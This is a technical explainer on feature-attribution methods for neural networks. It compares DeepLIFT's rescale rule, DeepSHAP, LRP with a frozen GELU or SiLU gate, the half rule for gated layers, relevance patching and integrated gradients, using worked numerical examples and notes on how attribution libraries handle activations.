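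The attributions also depend on which output is chosen, because completeness requires them to sum to that output's change from its reference value. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of $x_1+x_2$ and the reference is zero for both inputs, where the sigmoid is 0.5. With $x_1=50$ and $x_2=0$, the output is almost 1 and $x_1$ gets an attribution of about 0.5. With both inputs at 100, the output is still almost 1, so each gets about 0.25. The attribution of $x_1$ has halved although its contribution to the sum has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by attributing the value that enters the final sigmoid or softmax (the function that turns a network's class scores into probabilities). For softmax, they also subtract the average contribution across the classes, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

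### Several references

DeepSHAP averages the attributions over several references, as Shrikumar and colleagues do with shuffled DNA sequences. According to the documentation of SHAP, a library that implements DeepSHAP, the averaged attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over the references. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of references, while the error in the estimated average output shrinks as one over the square root of that number. According to the documentation, 100 references give a good estimate and 1,000 a very good one.

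Averaging attributions over several references gives a different result from using one averaged reference. For a GELU unit at $z=2$ with reference pre-activations of −1 and 1, the changes in output are 2.113 and 1.113, which average 1.613. A single reference at the midpoint, 0, gives a change of 1.954.

DeepSHAP is named after Shapley values, which come from game theory. An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the inputs switch from reference to actual values one at a time, over every possible order. Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation to these values. In the three-unit network there are two orders. Switching $x_1$ adds 0.937 if it goes first and 0.292 if it goes second, so its Shapley value is 0.615. The same calculation gives 0.001 for $x_2$. The rescale rule gave similar values, 0.579 and 0.037. Computing exact Shapley values takes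 a run for every combination of switched inputs, whereas DeepLIFT takes two forward passes and one backward pass per reference, however many inputs there are.

### Where two varying quantities multiply

The rescale and linear rules do not cover a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, so DeepLIFT loses completeness on the example from Ancona and colleagues, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Between the reference $(0,0)$ and the input $(2,1)$, the first ReLU's pre-activation goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, which gives a secant slope of 1/2. The second ReLU has a secant slope of 1. The ordinary derivative of the product with respect to each factor is the value of the other factor at the input, which is 1 for both. The attributions are then $2\times\tfrac12\times1=1$ for $x_1$ and $1\times1\times1=1$ for $x_2$. They sum to 2, but the output rises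 only from 0 to 1.

The secant slopes are correct and the error comes from the product. For two factors $a$ and $b$,

$$ab-\bar a\bar b=b\,\Delta a+a\,\Delta b-\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

The ordinary gradient includes the first two terms but omits the third, so it overshoots by $\Delta a\,\Delta b$, which is 1 in the example. Ancona and colleagues found a practical effect of this problem in recurrent networks with multiplicative gates, such as LSTMs, where DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and failed to give meaningful results.

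A symmetric rule restores completeness by using the average of each factor's reference and actual values:

$$ab-\bar a\bar b=\frac{b+\bar b}{2}\,\Delta a+\frac{a+\bar a}{2}\,\Delta b.$$

In the example, each input then gets 0.5. Unlike the secant slope, this equal split does not follow from completeness, because giving $x_1$ all of the credit would also make the total 1. The symmetric rule is a sensible convention for dividing an effect that needs both factors.

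We can check the symmetric rule on SiLU, which is a product, $z\,\sigma(z)$, whose two factors both depend on $z$. The rule gives a multiplier equal to the average of $\sigma$ at the two points plus the average of $z$ times $\Delta\sigma/\Delta z$. This equals the secant slope of SiLU, as completeness requires when $z$ is the only input.

### What the software does

Ancona and colleagues pointed out that their formulation makes these methods easy to implement, because a programmer only has to override the gradient of each activation function. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, does this for DeepLIFT. It joins the inputs and the references into one batch, runs the network once, and splits each recorded activation in half to get $\Delta z$ and $\Delta y$. During the backward pass, it replaces the activation's gradient with the incoming gradient times $\Delta y/\Delta z$. If $|\Delta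 z|$ is below a threshold, by default $10^{-10}$, it keeps the ordinary gradient.

That threshold is very low for the 32-bit numbers that networks often use. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so $\Delta z$ for a pre-activation of that size falls below the threshold only if the pre-activation equals its reference exactly. If they differ by one or two rounding steps, the ratio is unreliable. This matters when large changes in the inputs cancel within $\Delta z$, which can happen, because the ratio multiplies each of those changes. Captum lets users raise the threshold to suit their model's precision.

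Its supported activations include ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, SELU, softplus, sigmoid, tanh and GELU. It handles GELU both as a network module and as a plain function call, in the exact form and the tanh approximation. The code also contains the symmetric rule for products, with a version for the matrix multiplications in attention layers. If a model reuses the same activation module in several places, Captum cannot match the recorded values to the right place and stops with an error.

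SiLU is on neither of the two lists. Judging from the code, a call to PyTorch's built-in SiLU gets the ordinary gradient, without a warning that singles it out. For a SiLU unit that moves from 0.5 to 2, the secant slope is 0.967 and the tangent slope at 2 is 1.091, so the credit would be 13% too high. If the model's code instead wrote the function as $z$ times a sigmoid, the rules for products and sigmoids would apply and the slope would be right. With GELU, writing out the formula can instead introduce an error. The tanh approximation contains $z^3$, and Captum has a rule for squares but none for cubes, so the written-out version would mix secant slopes with one tangent slope. For a move from 0.5 to 2, this makes the credit about 5% too high. Two models that compute identical outputs can therefore get different attributions because their code writes the activation function differently.

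The tangermeme library looks up each operation in a dictionary and assumes that any missing operation is linear, so it also uses the ordinary gradient there. But it checks completeness on every run, warns if the discrepancy is large, and lets users register more operations. SHAP's deep explainer printed "unrecognized nn.Module" for a flattening layer and a pooling layer in the forum post *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*. *Question about `Warning unrecognized nn.Module`*, a PyTorch forum post that does not mention SHAP, reports the same wording for GELU and layer normalization. The message names the layer but not the slope used in place of the secant. SHAP also has an additivity check, on by default, which should catch a fallback to the ordinary gradient if the resulting error is large.

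PyHealth, a library for health-care models, applies the rescale rule only to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh modules, so it uses the ordinary gradient for GELU. It then multiplies all the attributions by a common factor so that their total matches the change in output.

| Library | Activation it does not recognise | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | ordinary gradient, no specific warning | reports the discrepancy on request |
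| SHAP | prints a warning that names the layer | checks by default |
| tangermeme | ordinary gradient | checks every run and warns |
| PyHealth | ordinary gradient | rescales the attributions to fit |

### The completeness residual as a test

Because DeepLIFT is complete when every operation has the right multiplier, any discrepancy points to a fault. The residual is

$$\sum_i R_i-\big(S(x)-S(\bar x)\big),$$

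and it should be zero apart from rounding. tangermeme's tutorial deliberately breaks the method by giving ReLU its ordinary gradient. The residuals for 20 references rise from below 0.001 to between 1.8 and 12.1.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* gives a more realistic case. A network predicts where a protein binds along a stretch of DNA, and a custom final layer multiplies the network's scores by their own softmax. With that layer missing from the dictionary, the residuals lay between 0.66 and 1.40. Once the author had registered it, they fell below $10^{-6}$. For a strong binding pattern, the faulty attributions highlighted the right letters but with inflated values, so they looked convincing. For a weaker pattern, the faulty attributions still showed a signal, and it vanished after the correction. The author ran the same faulty case through a version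 of Captum that did not yet have the rule for products, and it returned the wrong attributions without any warning.

Rounding also leaves a residual, and its size depends on the hardware. The author typically sees $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$ on an ordinary processor and $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ on a graphics processor, whereas an unregistered layer routinely gives more than 0.01. These figures should be compared with the size of the predictions, since a residual of $10^{-5}$ is serious if the predictions are no larger. If the cause is unclear, repeating the calculation with 64-bit numbers distinguishes rounding from an unregistered layer. This reduced the rounding residuals to about $10^{-16}$ on both kinds of processor, but it can't correct a wrong slope.

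The test can also fail when the attributions are correct. Genomics researchers usually adjust DeepLIFT's multipliers to account for each sequence position holding exactly one letter. Captum computed the residual after this adjustment and reported values between −2.3 and −3.8 for correct attributions. The residual has to be computed from the unadjusted multipliers, separately for each reference, before averaging.

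A small residual does not prove that the attributions are right. In the binding example, each softmax value from the custom layer depends on all the scores. Once the layer is registered, the rescale rule divides each output's change by the change in the matching score. This makes the total correct but gives that score credit for changes that the other scores caused.

PyHealth's final adjustment removes the residual regardless of the slopes used. In the three-unit GELU network, the ordinary gradient gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ attributions of 0.002 and −0.598. Multiplying both by −1.033 makes them add up to the true change of 0.616, but the resulting attributions, −0.002 and 0.618, are almost the reverse of the rescale rule's 0.579 and 0.037.

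## Why do recent methods hold GELU's gate constant?

The rescale rule needs two runs of the network, one on the reference input and one on the actual input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only the run on the actual input. Its usual rule for an activation function passes a unit's credit back unchanged, which is equivalent to using the slope $f(z)/z$. For GELU and SiLU this slope is the gate, so a programmer can apply the rule by treating the gate as a constant in the backward pass.

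### From relevance to a slope

In LRP, a number's share of the output is its relevance. Write $R_y$ for the relevance of a unit's output and $R_z$ for the relevance of its pre-activation. Arras and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the rule for elementwise activation functions as

$$R_z=R_y,$$

which they call the identity rule. An activation function has only one input, so there is nothing to divide.

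To find the slope, write each relevance as a value times a coefficient, $R_y=y\,c_y$ and $R_z=z\,c_z$. The coefficients do the job that derivatives do in gradient times input. The identity rule then gives $z\,c_z=y\,c_y$, so

$$c_z=\frac{y}{z}\,c_y=\frac{f(z)}{z}\,c_y.$$

Passing relevance back unchanged therefore differs from passing a gradient back unchanged, which would mean a slope of 1. For a GELU unit at $z=-1$, the identity rule's slope is 0.159.

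For GELU this slope is the gate, $\Phi(z)$. To get it from ordinary software, the programmer writes the activation as

$$y=z\cdot[\Phi(z)]_{\text{const}},$$

where the brackets mean that the backward pass treats $\Phi(z)$ as a fixed number. In PyTorch this is `z * Phi(z).detach()`. The output is the same as GELU's, so the network's predictions don't change, but the backward pass multiplies by $\Phi(z)$ instead of $\Phi(z)+z\,\varphi(z)$. Gradient times input on the altered network then gives the LRP scores in a single backward pass.

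*How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, a documentation page for the LRP library LXT, computes the slope by division instead. Its custom backward pass for SiLU multiplies the incoming gradient by $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)/(z+\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$. This quotient matches the gate except extremely close to zero. At exactly $z=0$, the quotient is 0, while the gate is 0.5.

### Why the gate and not the other factor

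Gradient times input gives a GELU unit excess credit of $z^2\varphi(z)$, which comes entirely from the derivative of the gate. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traces SiLU's excess to the same source and removes it by holding the gate constant.

GELU is the product of $z$ and the gate $\Phi(z)$, so one could instead hold $z$ constant and let the gradient through the gate. At $z=1$, that would credit the pre-activation with $z^2\varphi(z)=0.242$, although the output is 0.841. Holding the gate constant gives $z\,\Phi(z)$, which is exactly the output. Of the two choices, only holding the gate constant satisfies conservation, the LRP requirement that relevance stay the same from layer to layer.

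### When the identity rule equals the rescale rule

The rescale rule's secant slope is $f(z)/z$ when the reference pre-activation $\bar z$ is zero and $f(0)=0$. GELU, SiLU, tanh and ReLU all satisfy $f(0)=0$. Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT give identical scores for a whole network if the reference input is zero, no layer has a bias, and every activation function satisfies $f(0)=0$. Under these conditions, a zero input produces zero at every unit.

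The equality no longer holds when the unit has a bias. For example, a GELU unit with one input of weight 1 and a bias of 1 has a pre-activation of 1 and an output of 0.841 when the input is 0. When the input is 1, the pre-activation is 2 and the output is 1.954.

| Rule | Slope | Credit to the input | Credit to the bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1.113 | 1.113 | none | 1.113, the change in output |
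| Identity | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 1.954, the whole output |

The totals differ because the rescale rule divides the change from the reference, while the identity rule divides the whole output. The identity rule also assigns 0.977 to the bias, although the bias alone produces an output of only 0.841. The input raises the gate from 0.841 to 0.977, and the gate multiplies the bias as well as the input. The identity rule assigns the resulting gain of 0.136 to the bias, while the rescale rule assigns it to the input.

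The same calculation works for any bias $b$ and any number of inputs with reference values of zero. The inputs contribute $z-b$ to the pre-activation, so the identity rule gives them $(z-b)\,\Phi(z)$ in total. Subtracting the change in output that they cause leaves

$$(z-b)\,\Phi(z)-\big(f(z)-f(b)\big)=b\,\big(\Phi(b)-\Phi(z)\big).$$

If the inputs raise the pre-activation, they get too little credit when the bias is positive and too much when it is negative. In the earlier example with two inputs and a bias of −1, the excess is 0.683, so the inputs' scores added up to 1.683 even though the output rose by only 1.

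### Functions that miss the origin

GELU passes through the origin, so as $z$ approaches zero, the slope of the line from the origin to $(z, f(z))$ approaches 0.5, the slope of the tangent there. At zero, the sigmoid equals 0.5 and softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of ReLU, equals about 0.693, so for these functions the line becomes steeper without limit as $z$ approaches zero.

| $f(z)/z$ at | $z=1$ | $z=0.1$ | $z=0.01$ | $z=-0.01$ |
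|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.841 | 0.540 | 0.504 | 0.496 |
| tanh | 0.762 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sigmoid | 0.731 | 5.25 | 50.2 | −49.8 |
| Softplus | 1.31 | 7.44 | 69.8 | −68.8 |

When a sigmoid's pre-activation changes from 0.01 to −0.01, its output hardly changes, but the slope ε-LRP uses, output divided by pre-activation, jumps from about 50 to about −50. Only the small constant that ε-LRP adds to the denominator keeps this slope finite at zero. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus units, and that the scores were concentrated on a few features. They suspect that these large slopes are the cause.

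The rescale rule avoids the problem by subtracting $f(0)$ before dividing. With a reference pre-activation of zero, its slope for the sigmoid approaches 0.25 as $z$ approaches zero. SiLU contains a sigmoid but is safe under the identity rule, because dividing SiLU by $z$ leaves only the sigmoid.

### The rule in transformers and Mamba

In *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, Wu and Ong (2021) applied LRP to BERT, which uses GELU units, after training it to classify the sentiment of reviews and tweets. Their derivation drops the derivatives of the activation functions, as the original 2015 LRP paper did. Wu and Ong justify this for monotonic functions, note that GELU is not strictly increasing, and leave the consequences to future work.

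In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) use the same line through the origin but work forwards. They split the vector at each position in the text into one part per input token (a word or piece of a word) and carry the parts through the network. At each GELU unit they multiply every part by $f(z)/z$, so the parts still add up to the unit's output. They considered giving each part its own slope, which might follow the curve more closely, but decided this would need more justification.

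DecompX also holds attention weights and normalization factors at their actual values. If it leaves out the biases, its scores should therefore match gradient times input on a network with the same quantities frozen. DecompX's forward calculation gives scores for every output class at once but must carry many vectors, while a backward pass gives scores for one output at a time. The version of DecompX that includes the biases divides each one among the tokens in proportion to the size of the dot product between the bias and each token's part. This makes the token scores add up to the output, but a token can gain credit merely because its part happens to line up with a bias.

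Modarressi and colleagues, like Wu and Ong, assume a monotonic activation function. They set aside GELU's dip below zero because the values there are small. GELU's output is never below −0.17, but the credits of individual inputs can be much larger. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −4 to a GELU unit without a bias. The pre-activation is −1, the gate is 0.159, and the identity rule gives the inputs credits of 0.476 and −0.635, which add up to the correct output of −0.159. Removing the first input would move the pre-activation to −4 and raise the output to almost zero, so that input's effect is about −0.159. Its credit under the identity rule is three times as large and has the opposite sign. Because the gate is always positive, every input that raises $z$ gets positive credit, even where GELU slopes downwards.

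According to Arras and colleagues, early LRP implementations for transformers used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped activation functions such as GELU in the MLP layers. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers attention, normalization and activation functions. LXT, the library built around it, uses the efficient implementation of Arras and colleagues and changes the gradient only at those three kinds of operation, because PyTorch's ordinary backward pass is already correct for the linear layers.

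*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies this form of AttnLRP to a forecasting model. The paper averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples and uses the result in place of the mean squared gradient. The two can rank inputs differently because relevance depends on an input's size as well as its gradient. In the earlier example, the first investment had more relevance but the second had a larger gradient. The substitution is safer when the inputs have similar scales.

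Mamba models carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found three places in the Mamba architecture where gradient times input fails to conserve relevance. The first is the SiLU units, whose gate they freeze. The second is the update of the running state, whose parameters depend on the current input, and they freeze those parameters. The third is a product of two activations, which needs a different fix.

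Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested conservation by comparing the sum of the input scores with the network's output. They used a Mamba language model with 130 million parameters on movie reviews and a related image model on photographs. The two numbers were far apart for gradient times input and much closer for MambaLRP. They attribute the remaining gap to biases, whose relevance they do not assign to any input.

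### OMENN's comparison with the gradient

Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues (2024), in *OMENN*, arrive at the constant gate differently. They write every layer as a matrix that depends on the input, so for a given input the whole network is a single matrix. GELU fits this form because it multiplies each pre-activation $z$ by a number, $\Phi(z)$. They also add a channel of ones to the input and treat each bias as a weight on that channel, so the contributions of the input and the biases sum exactly to the network's output.

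To show how this differs from the gradient, they compare two points on the GELU curve.

| $z$ | GELU output | Tangent slope | OMENN's slope, the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.75 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

(The paper prints 0.22 for the last value.) Gradient times input gives almost no credit at either point, but multiplying the gate by $z$ gives the right output at both.

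Wróbel and colleagues conclude that the gradient is incorrect at −0.75. That is true for the whole output, but for a small change the correct slope is the gradient, not the gate. The gate also equals the secant slope only when the reference is zero. With a reference of −4, the output falls by 0.17 as $z$ rises to −0.75, so the secant slope is −0.05.

One test on ViT-B/16, an image model with GELU units, measured how well attributions predict the outcome when random parts of an image are set to zero. The correlation was 0.053 for OMENN and 0.032 for the plain gradient, with overlapping error ranges. Both correlations are very weak, and OMENN also freezes attention weights and normalization factors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of GELU's slope. To produce its final maps, OMENN also discards negative contributions, removes outliers and smooths the result, so the maps no longer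 have to add up to the output.

### Gated layers and the half rule

Many recent language models replace the plain MLP layer with a gated one. It computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, $g=\sum_i a_i x_i$ and $u=\sum_i c_i x_i$, and multiplies them after applying SiLU to the first:

$$h=\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot u=\sigma(g)\,g\,u.$$

With the gate $\sigma(g)$ held constant at $s$, the output $h=s\,g\,u$ still contains a product of two quantities that depend on the inputs. Its derivative with respect to one input is $s(a_i u+c_i g)$. Multiplying by $x_i$ and adding over all inputs gives

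$$\sum_i x_i\,s\,(a_i u+c_i g)=s\,(g\,u+u\,g)=2h.$$

Gradient times input thus assigns twice the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the doubling this way and also from a theorem of Euler's. Doubling all the inputs multiplies $s\,g\,u$ by four, and for any function with that property, the inputs times their derivatives add up to twice the function.

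The half rule repairs this by dividing the gradient by 2 at the product. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues implement it for Mamba by writing the output as

$$0.5\,(z_A z_B)+0.5\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}},$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the two factors. The value is unchanged, but only half of it passes a gradient back.

For $g=1$ and $u=2$, the output is 1.462. The total attribution is 3.317 with the ordinary gradient. Freezing the gate reduces it to 2.924, and the half rule reduces it to 1.462, or 0.731 for each factor.

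Without the half rule, the error would change which components look important, not just the overall scale of the scores. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model that Arora and colleagues study, has 32 gated layers. Credit that passes through all of them would double 32 times, growing by a factor of about four billion, while credit that skips them along the residual stream would not double at all.

Other rules besides the half rule also satisfy conservation. For example, freezing all of $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ and giving all the credit to $u$ would still produce the right total. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues preferred the half rule because it stays closer to the direction of the gradient, and it performed better in their tests. The half rule also agrees with DeepLIFT's symmetric rule for products when both factors have a reference of zero, since each factor's multiplier is then half the value of the other.

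SiLU is also a product, $z\,\sigma(z)$, but the half rule would not work inside it. The doubling argument requires both factors to grow in proportion to the input, and $\sigma(z)$ does not. At $z=1$, halving SiLU's gradient would give a credit of 0.464, while the output is 0.731.

### Relevance patching uses the gate of one run

Relevance patching (RelP) brings these coefficients into the search for circuits. Let $a$ be a component's activation in the run that receives the patch and $a'$ its activation in the run that supplies it. Rezaei Jafari scores the component by

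$$(a'-a)\cdot\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the LRP coefficient from the receiving run. Attribution patching has the same form with the gradient in place of $\rho$.

RelP treats the gates of GELU and SiLU and the scaling factors of the normalization layers as constants in the backward pass. For the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, which have gated layers, Rezaei Jafari added the half rule. The paper also lists a rule that freezes attention weights, but the experiments did not use it, so the gradient still passed through those weights.

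RelP has the pre-activations from both runs available, but it does not use the secant slope between them. Suppose that a GELU unit's pre-activation is $z$ in the receiving run and would move to $z'$. With the gate of the receiving run, the predicted change in output is $\Phi(z)(z'-z)$, which misses the true change by

$$\Phi(z)(z'-z)-\big(f(z')-f(z)\big)=z'\,\big(\Phi(z)-\Phi(z')\big).$$

The prediction is exact only if the unit moves to zero or doesn't move at all.

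| $z$ to $z'$ | True change | RelP's gate | Tangent slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.317 | −0.167 |
| 1 to −1 | −1.000 | −1.683 | −2.167 |
| 1 to 1.1 | 0.109 | 0.084 | 0.108 |

For the two large moves, the gate's estimate is closer to the true change than the tangent's and has the right sign, but it is still far off. For the small move, the tangent's estimate is about 1% too low and the gate's is 23% too low. The gate's percentage error does not vanish as the move shrinks, because the gate leaves out the term $z\,\varphi(z)$.

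The same problem prevents completeness for the difference between two prompts. Consider a network without gated layers in which the backward pass freezes every gate, attention weight and normalization factor at its value for input $x$. This turns the network $M$ into a linear function $L$ (plus a constant from the biases) that agrees with it at $x$. If the inputs change to $x'$, their scores add up to

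$$L(x')-L(x)=L(x')-M(x).$$

Completeness would require the attributions to sum to $M(x')-M(x)$, but $L(x')$, the output for the new input with the old gates, generally differs from $M(x')$. RelP matched real patching better than attribution patching did in nearly all of Rezaei Jafari's comparisons, but this is an experimental result that conservation doesn't guarantee.

Arora and colleagues apply RelP to individual neurons in gated layers, where a neuron's activation is the product $h$. They freeze SiLU's gate, the attention weights and the normalization factors, and add the half rule. The paired version of their score multiplies the coefficient by the difference in the neuron's activation between two prompts, as Rezaei Jafari does, while the unpaired version multiplies it by the activation itself, which is the same as using a reference of zero. Their completeness proof is for input times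 gradient, measured from zero, so it supports the unpaired version but not the paired one.

They also score the connections between neurons. The weight of a connection is the first neuron's activation times the derivative of the second neuron's activation in the altered network. If the gradient can pass through the MLP layers between them, the weight includes effects through other neurons. Blocking the gradient at those layers leaves only the direct effect.

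One of their case studies uses the unpaired score on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They took the sum of the model's five highest next-token scores as the output and kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of it. They then picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named capitals of other states. This is good evidence that the method found neurons that matter to the answer. They did not trace the same question with GELU-style tangent or secant slopes in place of the frozen gate, so we can't tell from this case study how much the choice of slope contributed.

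## When does integrated gradients differ from the rescale rule?

The rescale rule and the constant gate both assign a slope to every unit. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, instead averages the gradient of the whole network along a straight path from the reference $\bar x$ to the actual input $x$:

$$R_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

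The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered, so at $\alpha=0.5$ every input is halfway between its reference and its actual value.

Completeness follows from calculus. At each point on the path, the output changes with $\alpha$ at the rate $\sum_i(x_i-\bar x_i)\,\partial S/\partial x_i$. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change, $S(x)-S(\bar x)$. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, point out that the argument works for any path between the two points and for continuous functions with kinks, such as ReLU networks. They describe the average gradient as the nonlinear counterpart of a weight in a linear model.

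### Why the methods agree for one layer

Take a single unit, $y=f(z)$ with $z=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$. Its derivative with respect to input $i$ is $w_i f'(z)$. Because the inputs move along a straight line, the pre-activation moves evenly from $\bar z$ to $z$, and the average derivative is

$$\int_0^1 w_i f'(\bar z+\alpha\,\Delta z)\,d\alpha=w_i\,\frac{f(z)-f(\bar z)}{\Delta z}.$$

The fraction on the right is the secant slope. Multiplying by $\Delta x_i$ gives $w_i\,\Delta x_i\,\Delta y/\Delta z$, which is the rescale attribution. If $\Delta z$ is zero, the pre-activation stays constant and the average is $f'(\bar z)$, the same derivative that DeepLIFT uses in that case.

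Integrated gradients and the rescale rule also agree for a network with one hidden layer whose output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, because both methods add up the units' contributions. In a network without products of activations, the two methods can differ only if some path from input to output passes through at least two activation functions.

### What a second activation function changes

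Suppose that the output is $y=f(s)$ and that $s$ is itself the output of a network with one hidden layer. Let $v_i(\alpha)$ be the rate at which input $i$ changes $s$ at point $\alpha$ on the path. The two attributions are

$$R_i^{\text{IG}}=\int_0^1 f'\big(s(\alpha)\big)\,v_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha,\qquad R_i^{\text{rescale}}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta s}\int_0^1 v_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

The rescale rule multiplies each input's total contribution to $s$ by one slope. Integrated gradients multiplies each small contribution along the path by the slope of $f$ at that point. An input that changes $s$ mostly where $f$ is steep therefore gets more credit from integrated gradients than from the rescale rule.

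Squared ReLU, $\max(0,z)^2$, keeps the arithmetic simple. Let $x_2$ pass through one such unit while $x_1$ goes straight on, and let a second such unit produce the output. For positive inputs,

$$s=x_1+x_2^2,\qquad y=s^2.$$

With both inputs at 1 and a reference of 0, $s$ rises from 0 to 2 and $y$ from 0 to 4.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 5/3 | 7/3 | 4 |
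| Gradient times input | 4 | 8 | 12 |

For the rescale rule, the outer secant slope is $4/2=2$ and the inner one is 1, so both inputs get 2. For integrated gradients, both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the path, so $s=\alpha+\alpha^2$ and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1}=2s=2\alpha+2\alpha^2,\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2}=2s\cdot2\alpha=4\alpha^2+4\alpha^3.$$

Their averages are $1+\tfrac23=\tfrac53$ and $\tfrac43+1=\tfrac73$.

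The outer slope, $2s$, averages 5/3 along the path, less than the secant slope of 2, because $s$ rises unevenly and has reached only 0.75 at the halfway point. The inner slope for $x_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, so the product of the two averages is 5/3. The average of their product is higher, 7/3, because both slopes are largest near the end of the path.

Both answers add up to 4, so completeness doesn't determine which is better. Shapley values match the rescale rule here, because each input adds 1 if it switches on first and 3 if it switches on second, which averages to 2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree more sharply on $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a reference of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input along the whole path, while Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who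 discuss this case, call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

Integrated gradients and the rescale rule differ only slightly on the three-unit GELU network used earlier to illustrate DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients attributes 0.596 to $x_1$ and 0.020 to $x_2$, while the rescale rule attributes 0.579 and 0.037. For each input, the integrated gradients value lies between the rescale value and the Shapley value. Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a one-step approximation to integrated gradients that is usually good, especially in simple models.

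### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT and LRP on a different ground, implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines this as the requirement that an attribution depend only on the mathematical function the model computes, not on how the model computes it. Gradients meet this requirement because a function has the same derivatives however it is written. Integrated gradients uses only gradients of the whole network, so it meets the requirement too.

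The rescale rule uses the values of intermediate units, which can differ between two networks with identical outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair:

$$\begin{aligned}F(x_1,x_2)&=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\\ G(x_1,x_2)&=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).\end{aligned}$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when $x_1<1$, and there both networks output zero. At the input $(3,1)$, both output 1.

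| Method | Network $F$ | Network $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Rescale | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

With a reference of zero, the outer pre-activation in $F$ moves from −1 to 1, so its secant slope is 1/2. The inner slopes are both 1, so the rescale rule attributes $3\times\tfrac12$ to $x_1$ and $-1\times\tfrac12$ to $x_2$. In $G$, the outer pre-activation moves from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1, and the inner unit for $x_1$ moves from −1 to 2 with a slope of 2/3. The attributions are therefore $3\times\tfrac23$ and −1. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions for $F$ and $G$ because the output of each rises only over the second half of the path, where the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

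Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different attributions for the two networks, but this depends on how LRP treats biases. If it assigns all the relevance to the inputs and none to the biases, it gives the same two sets of attributions as the rescale rule. If each bias keeps its own share, as in the ε-LRP of Ancona and colleagues, the attributions are 3 and −1 for both networks, because ε-LRP matches gradient times input in ReLU networks. It doesn't match gradient times input in GELU networks, so there it doesn't guarantee the same attributions for equivalent networks.

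To explain why DeepLIFT fails the requirement, Sundararajan and colleagues write that the chain rule does not hold in general for finite differences. With $\Delta$ for the change between the reference and the actual input, their formula is

$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g}\neq\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g}.$$

Here $g$ is the input of a system, $f$ is its output and $h$ is an intermediate value. The two sides are in fact equal, because $\Delta h$ cancels. With one input and a single chain of units, the rescale rule and integrated gradients both attribute the whole change in output to that input. The two methods can differ only when there are several inputs, in how they divide the change among them.

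Products cause the same problem for LRP. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, prove it for AttnLRP's rule, which splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product. Their example is $x_1x_2x_3$ at the values 2, 3 and 4, with an output of 24. A network can compute it in two ways:

| Grouping | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
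| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

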